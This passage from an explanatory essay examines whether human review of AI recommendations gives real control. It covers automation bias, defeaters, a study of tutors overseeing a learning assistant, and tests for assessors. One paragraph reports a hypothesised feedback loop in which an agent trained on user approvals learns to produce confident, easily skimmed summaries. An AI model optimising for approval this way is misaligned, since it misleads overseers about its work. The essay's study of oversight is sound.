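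Their example of a loan officer is more persuasive. He thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident, and an AI rates the applicant as high risk. He knows that its training data contain too few people with irregular income from gig work, which this applicant has. He defers anyway because the system has usually been accurate. His mistake is to rely on its general record when he has a specific reason to doubt its rating of this applicant. Similarly, a 90% record is a good reason for the dispatcher to defer when she and the system have read the same ambiguous radar echo differently, but a poor one when she can see that the system hasn't used the latest radar image.

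### Reflection machines and defeaters

In the Delft paper, Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools for making deference harder. A reflection machine shows the reviewer questions before she acts, without recommending an answer. A dispatcher might see questions about what would have to be true for North to be unsafe, or which fact would change her mind. A defeater displays a reason to doubt the recommendation. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to distrust the data behind it, for example "this route uses a forecast from three hours ago". A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, such as "on the latest radar, the storm passes within 12 miles of North". Jovchevski and colleagues consider rebutting defeaters more suitable for countering automation bias.

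The case for both tools is mostly theoretical. The nearest evidence is research on cognitive forcing, where making people think first reduced reliance on wrong advice but barely changed overall accuracy. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that reflection machines also take time and that reviewers may learn to type whatever dismisses the question. They suggest varied follow-up questions that depend on what the reviewer wrote, which might keep answers from becoming routine as quickly but would lengthen every decision.

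A defeater takes the dispatcher less effort, because she can read it in a few seconds and check it against the map. Too many would overload her, or she would start to ignore them. A system that can detect that the radar contradicts its recommendation could often have changed the recommendation, so defeaters are likely to be most useful when they come from a separate source, such as an independent weather check that the route planner doesn't use. That check should examine all three routes, because dispatchers may start rejecting the recommended route without good reason if it is the only one that ever carries objections.

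### Review that makes a bad system acceptable

These remedies make sense only if human review is worth repairing. The legal and technology scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that people often cannot provide the oversight that policies demand, and that such policies can then legitimise governments' use of faulty algorithms. Suppose a system recommends 50 bad routes in every 1,000, and a regulator allows it because dispatchers are expected to catch half. If they catch only four, 46 bad routes go out instead of 25. Without the promise of review, the regulator might have refused the system or demanded a better one. The dispatchers also take the blame for errors they had little chance of stopping. Spatola calls this kind of oversight "procedural theater".

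*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse with use because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise a system instead of doing the work lose practice, so they are least prepared when it fails in an unusual way. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

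Their position paper has stronger support for some claims than for others. Decades of research on automation support its claim about the loss of skill, but the paper presents the feedback loop as a potential risk and doesn't demonstrate it in a working system. They also want to improve oversight, not abandon it, so their paper supports only the first half of Green's argument, that reviewers often can't do what the policy assumes.

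*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, makes the economic version of the objection. Organisations adopt general-purpose AI to save analysts' time, but meaningful oversight takes that same time and expertise. Suppose an airline dispatcher needs ten minutes to plan a reroute and eight to check the AI's properly, so the system saves two minutes. If the airline has cut staff on the assumption that it saves nine, she has one minute for checking, whatever the manual requires.

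This conflict is much less serious when checking is quicker than doing the work. Comparing a finished route with a radar image may take a minute, but checking an AI's summary of 500 witness statements could mean reading most of them. The policing paper itself describes oversight as workable for narrow tools, where the reviewer only has to judge whether an output makes sense in a wider context she knows. An assessor should therefore ask how long a proper check takes before accepting that review is compatible with large time savings.

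### What eight tutors could change

Defenders of human review can argue that it fails because organisations do it badly, and that good design, enough time and real authority can restore control. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They think tools alone can't cure fatigue or make up for missing expertise, so alongside better screens they recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and an end to productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also treats oversight first as a problem of organisation and then as one of interface design.

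*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) is a rare study of oversight work over several months. The researchers followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires. In the ninth week, they introduced six changes, which the tutors used for about three weeks.

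| Change | What the tutors made of it |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | Valued the control and found the work more stimulating |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Valued it, with one describing a sense of community |
| Comments on their own feedback | Useful, but too infrequent |
| One revision of the assistant, based on their feedback | Welcome, but they still doubted that their work had an effect |
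| Saving conversations for later | Little discussed; one tutor used it to get guidance from colleagues |
| Messages to students | Gave some tutors a more direct way to intervene, but little connection with students |

After the changes, seven of the eight rated their sense of mastery higher and the eighth rated it the same. Only one rated the work as more connected to other people than before. The rest rated it the same or less connected, even though they had praised the sharing page. Ratings of how tolerable the work was also fell somewhat, possibly because the end of term was approaching.

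The tutors had enough time and considerable freedom in how they worked, but very little authority, since the assistant changed only once in response to all their comments. One tutor complained that the job was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also lacked an agreed standard. One tutor realised they had criticised something in one conversation and asked for it in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but that somebody in charge has to set it.

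This supports only part of the reply. Better design made the work more interesting, but it couldn't make the tutors' comments take effect or show them what to look for. The study had eight people and no comparison group, and it introduced six changes at once, so it can't show which change helped. It also didn't measure whether tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes, which is what a defender of human review most needs to know. The popular filter might even have made them catch fewer, because tutors used it to find the most stimulating conversations, and a dull one can contain a serious error.

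The dispatcher has an advantage over the tutors because her choice takes effect immediately and she can see where the aircraft goes. But she needs a standard as much as they did. If the airline hasn't decided how much fuel an extra mile of clearance is worth, two careful dispatchers will handle the same storm differently, and nobody can say which was wrong.

### Four questions for an assessor

An assessor doesn't have to settle the philosophy before judging a particular screen. Four questions can be answered from records and tests.

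| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Could the reviewer see the alternatives? | Copies of the screen as it appeared, with the order and any options filtered out |
| Did the reviewer have time? | Minutes available per case in the busiest hours, and minutes a careful check takes |
| Could the reviewer refuse at no greater cost? | Clicks, typing and waiting for each choice, and what happened to people who refused |
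| Does the reviewer catch planted errors? | Errors caught and correct recommendations rejected, with the number of cases |

A list of available features isn't enough to answer the first question. The dispatcher's software may let her draw her own route, but if that function is two menus away and nobody has used it in a year, she hasn't realistically had that alternative. The contrary evidence also has to be easy to get to. Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. But a log that records only "North accepted" won't show that North was large, green and already selected, so the airline should store the layout with the decision.

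A reviewer can have enough time on average and still have too little when cases arrive together. Suppose a careful check takes four minutes, and a dispatcher has three hours in a shift to review 40 storm reroutes. She has an average of 4.5 minutes for each. But if 20 of them arrive within one hour, she has only three minutes for each of those even if she stops all other work, and probably much less with the telephone ringing. Those are also the reroutes for which a second look is most valuable.

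Rejecting a recommendation can have consequences for the reviewer later. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom thought tools for predicting reoffending weren't particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their professional risk. They also describe doctors who fear that a prescription-monitoring system will flag them as overprescribers if they don't follow its recommendations. An assessor who only counted clicks would miss both problems. Assessors should compare how managers treated people who wrongly overrode the system with how they treated people who wrongly followed it, and check how often supervisors reversed overrides.

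Planted errors provide the most direct evidence of whether a reviewer has meaningful control. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers can misuse to rate individuals.

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. Ten minutes per storm won't help a dispatcher whose screen leaves out the best route, and a one-click override is little use if she can't tell when to use it. If the screen omits alternatives or makes refusing slower than accepting, the provider can usually change the software. If reviewers have too little time or are reprimanded for overrides, the employer has to change the job. If neither will make the necessary changes, a regulator should assess the system as if it acted without review and ask whether its own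 error rate is acceptable.
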